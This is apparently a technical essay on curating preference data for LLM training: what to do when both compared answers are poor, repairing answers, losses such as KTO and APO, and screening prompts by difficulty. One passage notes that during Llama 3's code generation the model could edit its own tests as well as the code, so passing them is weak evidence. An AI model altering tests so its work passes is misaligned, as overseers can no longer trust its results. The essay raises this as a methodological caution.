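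Real annotators tend to reject the same items. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators marked every acceptable reply in 400 situations. Both found none in 20 situations, and at least one found none in 46. On average, each annotator found none in about 8% of situations. If their judgments had been independent, both would have found none in about three situations, and at least one would have found none in about 63. A veto therefore probably removes fewer pairs than the simple formula predicts, but those it removes are concentrated in certain prompts.

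A majority rule removes fewer pairs. In the example with three annotators, removing a pair only when at least two of them mark "neither" discards 28% of the hard pairs and less than 1% of the easy ones.

In 2024, Meta filtered the code answers it used for SFT of Llama 3. An earlier version of the model could give each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only answers with both points. Benchmark results got worse because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, and found that this balance of quality and difficulty worked best. Meta doesn't say how much the results had dropped, and the filter applied to single answers, so this is only indirect evidence about preference pairs. But it shows that removing bad answers can do more harm than good if their prompts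 are removed too.

Filtering by preference strength can also keep pairs in which both answers are poor. Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which the annotator had marked the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". Two failing programs pass this filter if the annotator considers one much worse than the other.

### Sampling again

The easiest way to find a good answer is often to sample more answers from the model. For SFT, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used its reward model to pick the best. If each answer has a 10% chance of being acceptable, the chance of getting at least one acceptable answer is 65% with 10 samples and 96% with 30. If each has a 1% chance, those figures fall to 10% and 26%.

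Sampling more answers is less likely to help after two poor ones, because they suggest that the prompt is hard. Suppose each sampled answer has a 50% chance of being acceptable on half of a project's prompts and a 2% chance on the other half. For a prompt picked at random, ten samples have a 59% chance of including an acceptable answer. If the first two answers are poor, the prompt is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that ten more samples include an acceptable answer falls to 35%.

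Someone also has to recognize the good answer. A reward model whose training data contains only failures on such prompts may score another failure higher. Meta checked the code it generated for Llama 3 more directly. It ran the code through a parser and other automatic checks, had the model write tests, and returned any error messages to the model for another attempt. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. However, the model could change the tests as well as the code, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing independent tests. The program that deletes text would pass any tests in which the two people never edit the same sentence.

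If more samples from the same model don't help, a specialist model might. Meta built one for code by branching off Llama 3's main pretraining run and continuing on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than 85% of them code. When Meta collected preference data for code, annotators compared this specialist's answers. Training a specialist is expensive, but it raises the success rate on a whole class of prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to seek better answers. Adding them to DPO's training data widens the range of good answers the trained policy can reach, and repeating the process over several rounds moves that range further.

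Using a much stronger outside model's answers as the preferred ones can make the trained model worse. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used 32,000 prompts to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer GPT-4-turbo's answers to its own. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers. After DPO, even the best of 18 saved versions scored 5 points lower. SFT on the same GPT-4-turbo answers produced a version that scored 2.45 points higher than the original model.

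The researchers' explanation is that two independently written answers differ in many ways, mostly unrelated to quality, and that DPO uses any difference that lowers the loss. If a team gets a working program from a stronger model, using it for SFT is therefore safer than marking it "chosen" over a failed attempt by the model being trained and running DPO.

### Repairing one of the answers

Repairing an answer produces a better example that still resembles what the model writes. For Llama 3, Meta added an editing step after the comparison. Annotators improved the chosen answer themselves or told the model what to change. Some prompts thus had three answers, with a clear order:

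$$\text{edited} \succ \text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}$$

Thomas Scialom, who led this stage of training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, explained the purpose in a 2024 interview on the podcast Latent Space. Comparisons are cheaper than written answers, and in Scialom's experience they usually give better results, though one might expect written answers to work better for code, since code is either correct or not. As a compromise, annotators kept comparing answers and, when both were very bad, corrected the better one. Scialom said this lets the model get out of its "local minimum", a point from which no small change brings an improvement. If a model only produces programs that mishandle conflicting edits, comparing them can teach it which failure people mind least, but a corrected program shows it something it wasn't producing. Scialom gave no figures for how much this helped.

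Repairs also help the reward model, because when the annotator prefers the repaired program, the comparison ranks a working program above at least one of the failed ones.

Meta used a slightly different rule for conversations in which the model calls tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. Annotators compared two candidates for each message and, if both had major problems, edited one. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Without the edit, the next message would have built on a mistake, and the next pair would probably have been poor too.

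This rule also lets the annotator choose which answer to edit. An annotator might prefer the program that deletes text because it at least runs, but the crashing program is probably easier to repair. If the instructions say to edit the preferred answer, the annotator may have to make the harder repair.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, point out another advantage of editing. An annotator comparing two finished texts may find it hard to say which is better. An editor turns one text into another that is meant to be better, so the preference is reliable by construction. The researchers tested this on machine translation, where professionals routinely correct a program's output. They trained a language model on 7,000 corrected translations into German and 9,290 into Russian, and scored its translations with XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation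 quality with a maximum of 100.

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Preference training only | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| SFT on the corrected translations | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| SFT, then preference training | 97.48 | 94.40 |

The preference training here used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. It worked well for German, which the model could already translate. For Russian, the model often translated the instruction instead of the text, and preference training alone made only a modest difference. Berger and colleagues explain that such training changes which of two answers the model is more likely to give, but if both start out unlikely, both can remain so. When prompts are far too hard, a team should therefore use the repaired answers for SFT before using them as the chosen answers in preference pairs.

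A model can do the rewriting instead of annotators. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight the passages they liked or disliked in long answers about a document and give their reasons. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each two consecutive versions became a preference pair, with the later one as "chosen". This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

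The researchers trained one model on these pairs and another on plain choices between two answers. When people compared the trained models' answers, the first model had an Elo rating of 1634 and the second 1465, which means the first would win about 73% of the time. These ratings are imprecise because they come from only 263 human judgments on 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Training on every intermediate version was not clearly better than training on just the original and the final rewrite, which gave a rating of 1612. Highlighting and comparing a pair of answers took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than comparing alone.

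The researchers did not select pairs in which both answers were poor, though annotators marked far more passages they disliked (4.7 per answer) than passages they liked (0.5). The method also depends on the model being able to fix a problem once someone points it out. A model can plausibly fix a vague sentence in a summary, but a model that can't design a merge algorithm may write another broken one when told that the first loses text.

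Human edits can also go wrong. *HelpSteer3* (2025), the dataset from which HelpSteer3-Preference took its prompts and answers, had some annotators write feedback on an answer and others edit the answer to follow it. Some editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. A model trained on the edits often returned the answer unchanged. Nvidia used both kinds of failure as rejected examples, paired with good edits. A team that collects repairs should at least check that the edited answer differs from the original and that it now works.

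If neither answer is worth repairing, an expert can write a new one. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts judged whether each of the model's answers was acceptable. If one was acceptable and another wasn't, the two became a preference pair. Rejected answers could also be paired with an answer that an expert had written or approved, so one good answer could supply several pairs. Having experts write answers brings back the cost of written answers, but only for selected prompts.

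### Keeping the pair and recording that neither answer is acceptable

If nobody can supply a good answer at a reasonable price, the comparison may still be worth keeping, as long as annotators record that both answers failed. Meta did this for Llama 2's safety data by having annotators choose the safer answer and note whether each one was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs.

Meta trained one reward model on the annotators' choices alone and another with an extra loss term for the safety labels. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator chose.

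| Pair | Share of safety data | Choices only | With safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 18% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The reward model ranked pairs of unsafe answers at least as accurately as pairs of safe ones. It was more accurate when one answer was safe and the other unsafe. This suggests that labels on pairs of poor answers needn't be noisier than labels on pairs of good ones, at least for safety.

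The extra term hardly changed these figures, but with a fixed score threshold between safe and unsafe answers, it raised the share of unsafe answers the reward model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta doesn't report how many safe answers fell on the wrong side of the threshold, and a reward model could catch more unsafe answers just by giving everything lower scores. The accuracy figures can't rule this out, because they depend only on which answer in a pair scores higher.

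The same idea works for any standard of acceptability. One simple version adds a term for each answer to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in \{c,r\}} \big[a_i \log \sigma(r_i) + (1-a_i)\log(1-\sigma(r_i))\big]$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, $a_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. A score of 0 now marks the border between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

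Suppose the reward model gives the two failing programs scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The first part of the loss is 0.31, the same as it would be for scores of −1.8 and −2.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the second part is 2.26 for the positive scores and only 0.21 for the negative ones. Training therefore pushes both scores below zero while keeping the preferred program ahead.

Keeping a pair in which both answers are poor is fairly safe for a reward model, but DPO has no way to use the extra label that marks both as poor. Such a pair can go into the reward model's training data and be left out of DPO's.

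### Losses that can lower both answers

Developers usually modify DPO to stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely. For Llama 3, Meta added a term with a weight of 0.2 that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. This makes sense when the chosen answer is good, but when both answers are poor, it trains the model to imitate a poor one, such as a program that fails.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that doesn't need pairs at all. Each answer has its own label, desirable or undesirable, so a team can mark both failing programs as undesirable. Let $\rho$ be an answer's log-ratio, as in the DPO loss. The loss for a single answer is

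$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big] & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $\rho$ over the policy's own answers, which developers estimate roughly during training. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. The loss on an undesirable answer falls as that answer becomes less likely, whatever happens to the other answer to the same prompt.

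On hard prompts, most answers will be undesirable, so it matters whether KTO can handle such an imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. With 1,000 acceptable answers, 9,000 unacceptable ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, this gives a $\lambda_D$ between 9 and 13.5. The researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers in a dataset, adjusted the weights this way, and found that Llama 7B still did better than with DPO on the full data, according to GPT-4. But their undesirable answers were simply the rejected ones from ordinary preference data, many of which were probably usable. And if a dataset has no acceptable answers at all, no choice of weights satisfies the rule.

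To use preference data with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues labeled every chosen answer desirable and every rejected one undesirable, which they call "a naive assumption". A team that labels pairs of poor answers this way will again reward the program that deletes text, so it needs an acceptability label from the annotator.

KTO has two other drawbacks here. If both programs have the same label, KTO loses the information about which one is better. It also largely ignores an answer once the answer's probability has moved very far from its starting point. This protects the model from wrong labels but can keep it from learning hard examples.

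D'Oosterlinck and colleagues kept the pairs and proposed two losses that control which way each answer moves. With $s_c$ and $s_r$ as $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\rho$ for the chosen and rejected answers, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(s_c) + \sigma(s_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(s_c) - \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

APO-zero makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, but lowers the rejected one more. At the first step, APO-down acts only on the rejected answer, because the two terms cancel for the chosen one. Once a gap has opened between the answers, APO-down starts to make the chosen answer less likely too.

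The researchers recommend APO-zero when the chosen answers are better than what the model usually writes, and APO-down when they are worse. The table gives the change in Llama 3 8B Instruct's MixEval-Hard score, in percentage points, for the best of the 18 checkpoints in each run.

| Where the chosen answers came from | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, about 80% of them weaker | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
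| The model itself, the better of two answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| The model itself, revised by GPT-4-turbo | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |

The pattern fits the recommendation, but every figure is inflated because it comes from the best of 18 versions, chosen by their scores on the test itself. On a later version of the test, the three losses were within half a point of one another for the first group. The clearest result is for revised answers, where choosing the wrong loss lowered the score by more than 8 points. CH-Wang and colleagues found that APO-down worked best for their edited answers, and that DPO training sometimes collapsed completely on the step-by-step edits. They had already trained the model on the final rewrites, so the chosen answers in the pairs may no longer have been better than the model's own.

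A poor answer sampled from the model itself isn't necessarily worse than what the model usually writes. The better of two failing programs may be slightly better than its usual output for that prompt, in which case the recommendation is to use APO-zero, even though the program is useless. APO-down makes more sense if the team would rather have the model write almost anything else, such as an admission that it can't do the task. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the loss separately for each pair, for example by using a reward model's score, but did not test this. An annotator's record that neither answer is acceptable could also be used to choose the loss.

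Any loss that lowers the probability of both answers may shift that probability to new kinds of bad answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also describes this risk, which DPO shares. Lowering both answers is therefore safest when the dataset also contains good answers to similar prompts.

### Working through one failed coding pair

In the earlier example of two merge programs, A deletes text and B crashes on a missing function. The annotator marks A as slightly better, records that neither program is acceptable, and gives a reason for each judgment. This takes little extra time, and the pair can still be handled in any of the other ways later.

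An engineer then writes a short test in which both people change the same sentence. A program passes if the two copies end up identical and no text is missing. Both programs fail. The team has to have this test before it samples more answers, because otherwise it might not recognize a working program.

Next, the team samples ten more programs from the same model. If one passes and an engineer finds no other serious fault, the team uses it as the chosen answer and A and B as the rejected ones. If all ten fail, the model has failed twelve times out of twelve, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its success rate were above about 22%. The team might then try ten samples from a model specialized for code, but more samples from the original model are probably not worth generating.

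If the specialist fails too, a programmer gets a fixed amount of time to repair one of the two programs. B is the better one to repair, even though the annotator preferred A, because its design is sound. The programmer replaces the missing function and reruns the test. If B now passes, the team adds it to the SFT data and creates two preference pairs, one with the repaired program chosen over A and one with it chosen over the original B. The annotator's preference for A over the original B can stay in the reward model's data, since it doesn't conflict with either new pair.

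If time runs out, the original pair goes into the reward model's training data with both programs marked unacceptable, and stays out of the DPO data. A team that uses KTO can label both programs undesirable if it has enough acceptable answers to similar requests.

The team discards the pair only if the request is faulty, for example because it contradicts itself, or if nobody can tell whether the programs work. It also logs the type of prompt, so that someone will notice if most of the discarded pairs come from the same kind of difficult task.

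## Measuring a prompt's difficulty and screening prompts before annotation

Sampling an answer usually costs far less than a human label, so a team can see how its model handles a prompt before paying anyone to compare answers. If a program can check the answers, the team can count how many pass. Otherwise, it can score them with a reward model or have another model grade the prompt itself.

### Counting how many answers pass

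Suppose the model writes eight merge programs and two pass the tests. The estimated success rate is 0.25, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 3% to 65%. The chance of a mixed pair could therefore be anything from about 6% to its maximum of 50%, so eight samples provide little information about this one prompt. Eight failures aren't conclusive either, because a model with a success rate of 20% fails all eight times in 17% of cases.

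Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated that estimating a probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 35 repeated judgments if the true probability is 0.1 and 97 if it is 0.5. They were considering human labels and judged the cost unacceptable. The same calculation applies to sampled answers. Sampling 97 answers per prompt may be practical for a few important prompts but probably not for a whole collection.

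More samples don't help if the check is wrong. If the tests let through 10% of failing programs, a true success rate of 5% looks like 14.5%. Someone should read a few of the passing answers before trusting the count.

### How an average hides the difficulty of a set

Suppose the model's success rate is 5% on half of a project's prompts and 95% on the other half. The average is 50%, which would be ideal for a single prompt because half of its pairs would be mixed. But only 9.5% of the pairs from either kind of prompt are mixed, so 1,000 comparisons produce about 95 mixed pairs, not 500. Of the other pairs, about 450 contain two poor answers and about 450 contain two acceptable ones.

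A team can't see this from the average pass rate alone. A histogram of the estimates is better, but with eight samples per prompt, chance widens the spread. Even if every prompt had a success rate of exactly 50%, the estimates would range from about one pass in eight to seven in eight.

It is more reliable to count the mixed pairs among the samples. If $k$ of $n$ answers pass, the share of all possible pairs that are mixed is

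$$\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

With two passes in eight, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are mixed, or 43%. The figure for one prompt is as rough as before, but the errors average out over many prompts. For 200 randomly chosen prompts with eight samples each, the standard error of the average is at most about 2 percentage points. The average predicts the share of mixed pairs annotators will see, but only if they compare two independent answers from the same model, sampled with the same settings.

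### Scores and grades for open-ended prompts

Most requests have no automatic check. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, instead measure difficulty by the average score that a reward model gives to $N$ sampled answers:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x, y_i)$$

On this measure, a lower average reward-model score means a harder prompt. But preference labels don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another, so a prompt may have a low average because the model answers it badly or because the reward model gives low scores to that whole type of request.

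In practice, difficulty rankings made with different models agree fairly well. Xiao and colleagues ranked the roughly 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback with two reward models that had different training data and losses. The rank correlation was about 0.72, and the hardest quarters of the two rankings shared more than 9,400 prompts, or about 62%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When they instead changed the model that wrote the answers, the correlation was about 0.68. Another model's results can therefore serve as a rough first screen, but more than a third of the prompts in the hardest quarter would differ.

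They also compared their ranking with GPT-4o's difficulty grades for 800 prompts and report that the two methods placed a prompt in the same difficulty quarter in more than 85% of cases. This agreement is surprisingly high, given how often the two reward models disagreed about which prompts belonged in the hardest quarter.

Xiao and colleagues consider ten answers per prompt enough because the distribution of average scores across all prompts looked much the same with twenty. But individual prompts can change rank even if the overall distribution stays the same. They also cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05 as support, although a low p-value in that test is evidence that the two distributions differ. A safer check is to score the same prompts twice, with newly sampled answers each time, and see how many stay in the same quarter of the ranking.

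A prompt with ten mediocre answers can also have the same average score as one with five excellent and five useless answers, but the second gives annotators much more to compare. The spread of the scores, which is the basis of preference variance, distinguishes the two prompts but is hard to estimate from a small sample. With ten answers and bell-shaped scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%.

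Neither the average nor the spread shows whether any answer is acceptable, and some prompts will always fall in the hardest quarter, however good the model is. To estimate success rates from scores, a team can have annotators judge a few hundred answers as acceptable or not and look for the score above which most are acceptable. It should do this separately for each type of task, because the threshold may differ.

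A model can grade a prompt's difficulty without any sampled answers, as Meta had one do for some of Llama 3's training data. The grade is based only on the prompt, so it doesn't account for which model will answer. Such grades can help sort a large collection, but the team still needs samples from its own model to learn which prompts are hard for that model.

### Hard prompts, close pairs and broken prompts

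Papers on selecting preference data use "difficulty" for at least three different things, and much of their advice conflicts only because of this.

| What is "difficult" | Example | What the sampled answers look like | What a team can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is hard for the model | The program that merges two people's edits | Most of them fail | Repair an answer, or wait for a stronger model |
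| The two answers are close in quality | Two clear explanations of why the sky is blue | About equally good | Allow a tie, or sample more varied answers |
| The prompt is unclear or broken | "Fix the bug in this function", with no function attached | Guesses, refusals and requests for the missing code | Clarify the prompt or drop it |

A low average score doesn't distinguish a hard task from a broken prompt, since the model does badly on both. A person can usually tell them apart in a few seconds by reading the prompt. The distinction matters because a hard prompt may be the most valuable in the collection once someone supplies a good answer, while an answer to a broken prompt teaches the model to guess.

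A hard prompt can also produce a pair that is easy to judge, such as one merge program that works and one that crashes. Pairs like this are about the best a project can hope for, and a team that drops hard prompts because it has read that "easy examples are better" will lose them.

### Training on the hardest prompts

Xiao and colleagues tested how useful hard prompts are in self-play training, where a model learns from comparisons between its own answers. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on that pair. They compared the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback with equally large random samples from the other three quarters. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is an average over three samples.

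| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Training on the hardest prompts improved all three models, but Tülu and Mistral improved more with the easier ones. For Llama, the difference was within the variation between samples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is no larger than Tülu but had received much more training, so the same collection may have contained fewer prompts that were too hard for it.

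Leaving out the hardest quarter of prompts improved Tülu and Mistral slightly over training on all of them. Keeping only the easiest 30% worked better still, raising Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xiao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to compare different shares and found 30% to be best. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full set were smaller, at 1.3 and 1.9 points.

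Xiao and colleagues then tried replacing the chosen answers to the hard prompts with better ones, either the best of 20 samples or an answer from the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. Neither replacement beat ordinary training on the full set, and in one run with the larger model's answers Tülu's win rate dropped to 26.1%. They conclude that the limit is the model's capacity, not the quality of the chosen answers.

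I don't think that follows.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw DPO damage a model when all the chosen answers came from a stronger model, and the same may have happened in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Even the best of 20 samples can also be a failure if the prompt is hard enough. SFT on repaired answers would be a fairer test, but Xiao and colleagues didn't try it.

The result gives a team with human annotators a reason to buy fewer plain comparisons on the hardest prompts and spend the money on repairs instead, but not a reason to delete those prompts. A reward model supplied every label in these experiments, so the results might differ with human labels.

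### Filtering or rewriting poor prompts

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, set out to filter out flawed prompts. They reasoned that an unclear prompt leads to some very bad answers and to large differences between answers, so the answers alone can reveal it. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 64 answers to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They kept a prompt only if its worst answer was in the upper half for both score and length, and the gap between its best and worst answers was in the lower half.

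Only 4,538 prompts remained. DPO on these gave a length-adjusted win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4% for all 20,000, and raised the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 43.1. Filtering with grades from Llama 3.1 405B, which was given only the prompts, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate slightly but raised the Arena-Hard score to between 40.7 and 42.0.

RIP reduced the share of prompts that two AI judges both considered low-quality from 22.9% to 8.9%. But if those shares hold for the whole set, about 73% of the prompts it removed were not low-quality by the same standard. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with large gaps aren't necessarily bad and often concern coding and other technical subjects. RIP would probably remove the merge request, since its worst answers are very bad and a rare working program would make the gap large.

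The worst of 64 answers is also unrepresentative of the two an annotator sees. Even if the model gives an acceptable answer 90% of the time, the chance that all 64 are acceptable is about 0.1%. RIP therefore measures how badly the model can fail on a prompt rather than how often it fails.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues used human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Filtering raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%, but the best filter used only the length of the rejected answer. They report that, on validation prompts, filtering by the rejected answer's rating or by the gap between the two answers' ratings also helped. All three measures may therefore be useful for choosing prompts when people do the rating, and length is the simplest to apply.

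In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) rewrote unclear prompts instead of dropping them. They first graded 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts for quality and sampled answers to each. Both the best and the worst answers scored higher when the prompt was clear, so a poor prompt limits how good the chosen answer can be, however many answers a team samples.

In the main experiment, the model being trained wrote two answers to each of 32,000 prompts. If the lower-scoring answer fell below a threshold, GPT-4o graded the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity, completeness and whether it was answerable, and then rewrote it. The model answered the new version, and the process repeated up to three times. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for Llama 3 8B after DPO.

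| Training prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.9% |
| Original, filtered by reward | 9.0% |
| Original, filtered with RIP | 8.6% |
| Rewritten | 18.8% |

RIP did worse here than no filtering, possibly because UltraFeedback contains fewer broken prompts than raw chat logs do, so a strict filter mostly removes good ones. The number of answers sampled per prompt may also matter. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the gain from filtering was about 70% larger with 64 answers than with 8.

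The benefit of rewriting varied. Mistral 7B's win rate rose only from 13.0% to 14.6%. Much of Llama's gain seems to come from having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts at all, since its win rate reached 16.2% without the seven criteria and 19.5% in a matching run with them.

Rewriting cost about $0.0026 per prompt, which is negligible next to the cost of a human label. The larger risk is that rewriting changes the task. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core of the task. When annotators write their own prompts, showing them two sample answers and letting them fix the wording themselves is simpler. When the prompts come from real users, a team should leave some of the unclear ones as they are, because users will keep sending unclear prompts and the model has to learn when to ask for clarification.

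Lee, Lee and Chang also checked whether people agreed with the reward model about which prompts needed rewriting. People agreed with it in 76.7% of cases, but with only 30 prompts the 95% interval is about 59% to 88%. A reward model can find candidates for rewriting, but a person should decide whether to rewrite a prompt that will get several human labels.

### Choosing pairs by the gap between the answers

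Choosing prompts by how much the answers differ predates most of this work. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tried to reduce ties when people compare two models. They ranked prompts by the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to the words of their own answers, and had annotators start with the largest differences. For two sizes of Flan-T5, an early family of instruction-following models, this cut ties among the top 20% of prompts by 54% compared with a random order. For two Dolly models, the reduction was 22%. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, one version of the measure cut ties by about 10% and the other increased them slightly.

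The method takes little compute because it requires no reward model, but a large difference doesn't mean that either answer is good. Boubdir and colleagues counted "both bad" votes as ties and didn't report them separately, so their results don't show whether the method avoids pairs of poor answers. They intended the method for deciding what to annotate first on a limited budget, and advise against using it to exclude prompts.

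Later studies used reward models to measure the gap, and several favor pairs with large gaps. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) select such pairs to reduce the effect of noisy data. Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that pairs with smaller gaps are noisier. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from a human-labeled dataset 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for less than 40% of pairs and matched the human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time for more than half of pairs and matched the human label 83% of the time.

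Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by how poorly a model predicts a preference it wasn't trained on. They trained a model with DPO on half of a dataset, calculated its loss on each pair in the other half, and repeated this with different splits. Pairs with higher loss counted as more difficult. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama 3 8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

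They argue that the difficult pairs are beyond the model's capacity. In tests with a smaller dataset and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Rankings from the 3-billion-parameter model also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but less than the larger model's own rankings did. RIP showed the same pattern when a small model filtered prompts for a large one. A team should therefore measure difficulty with the model it is training, and measure it again after the model improves.

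Wrong labels could also explain this result. Gao and colleagues tested that explanation by reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs, which didn't help, so most of those labels probably weren't wrong. But reversing random choices leaves them random, so the test can't rule out that many of the difficult pairs were near-ties on which annotators chose at random.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give nearly the opposite advice to Gao and colleagues. They take a model already trained with DPO and calculate $\Delta$, the difference inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, for each pair. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest $\Delta$, because DPO's loss gives those pairs the most weight. The loss that Gao and colleagues use, $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, is highest when $\Delta$ is smallest, so their method would discard these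 pairs if it calculated $\Delta$ with the same model.

The evidence for keeping small gaps is weaker. In DPO training on four datasets, the selected tenth of pairs beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is close to the usual error on that benchmark. For reward models, the selected tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets, but the full data gave a better overall score on three of them. Qi and colleagues also found that Gao and colleagues' method did worse, but they kept only the easiest 10% of pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half for UltraFeedback.

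Another problem with selecting the smallest $\Delta$ is that Qi and colleagues rank by the signed value, which is negative when the trained model favors the answer that annotators rejected. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, the selected tenth consists entirely of such pairs. Some will be valuable corrections and others labeling mistakes, and $\Delta$ alone can't separate them.

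Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to settle the question by assuming access to a reward model that gives the true quality of every answer. Under that assumption, pairs with large quality gaps consistently gave better results than pairs with small ones for reward models, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the researchers added noise to the scores. Training on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

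In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues point to another reason for the conflict. Measuring the gap between two answers with a reward model and with the policy can lead to contradictory judgments of the same pair, so they propose a measure that combines the two. This makes sense because if one answer is clearly better but the policy doesn't yet favor it, the label is likely to be reliable and the policy still has something to learn from it.

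On balance, large gaps in quality look like the better choice, although *AIR* found that moderate gaps did better than very large ones. "Easy" here describes the pair, not the prompt, so these results don't favor easy prompts. A team can estimate the gap with a reward model before annotation, but it can't calculate the loss or $\Delta$ until someone has labeled the pair, so those two measures are more useful for choosing which labels a second annotator should check.

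### Screening a batch of prompts

Eight samples are too few to judge one prompt, but screening with them can still improve a batch. Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time on 80% of a project's prompts and 50% of the time on the rest. Without screening, 17.6% of pairs would be mixed. The team samples eight answers to each prompt and keeps the prompts with two to six passes.

This keeps 93% of the prompts with a success rate of 50% and only 6% of the hard ones. Hard prompts now make up about 20% of the batch, and the share of mixed pairs rises to 42%. To get 1,000 prompts, the team must start with about 4,300 and sample about 34,500 answers. Getting the same number of mixed pairs without screening would take nearly 1,400 more comparisons, or about $6,900 at $5 each. Screening therefore saves money if sampling and checking an answer costs less than about 20 cents.

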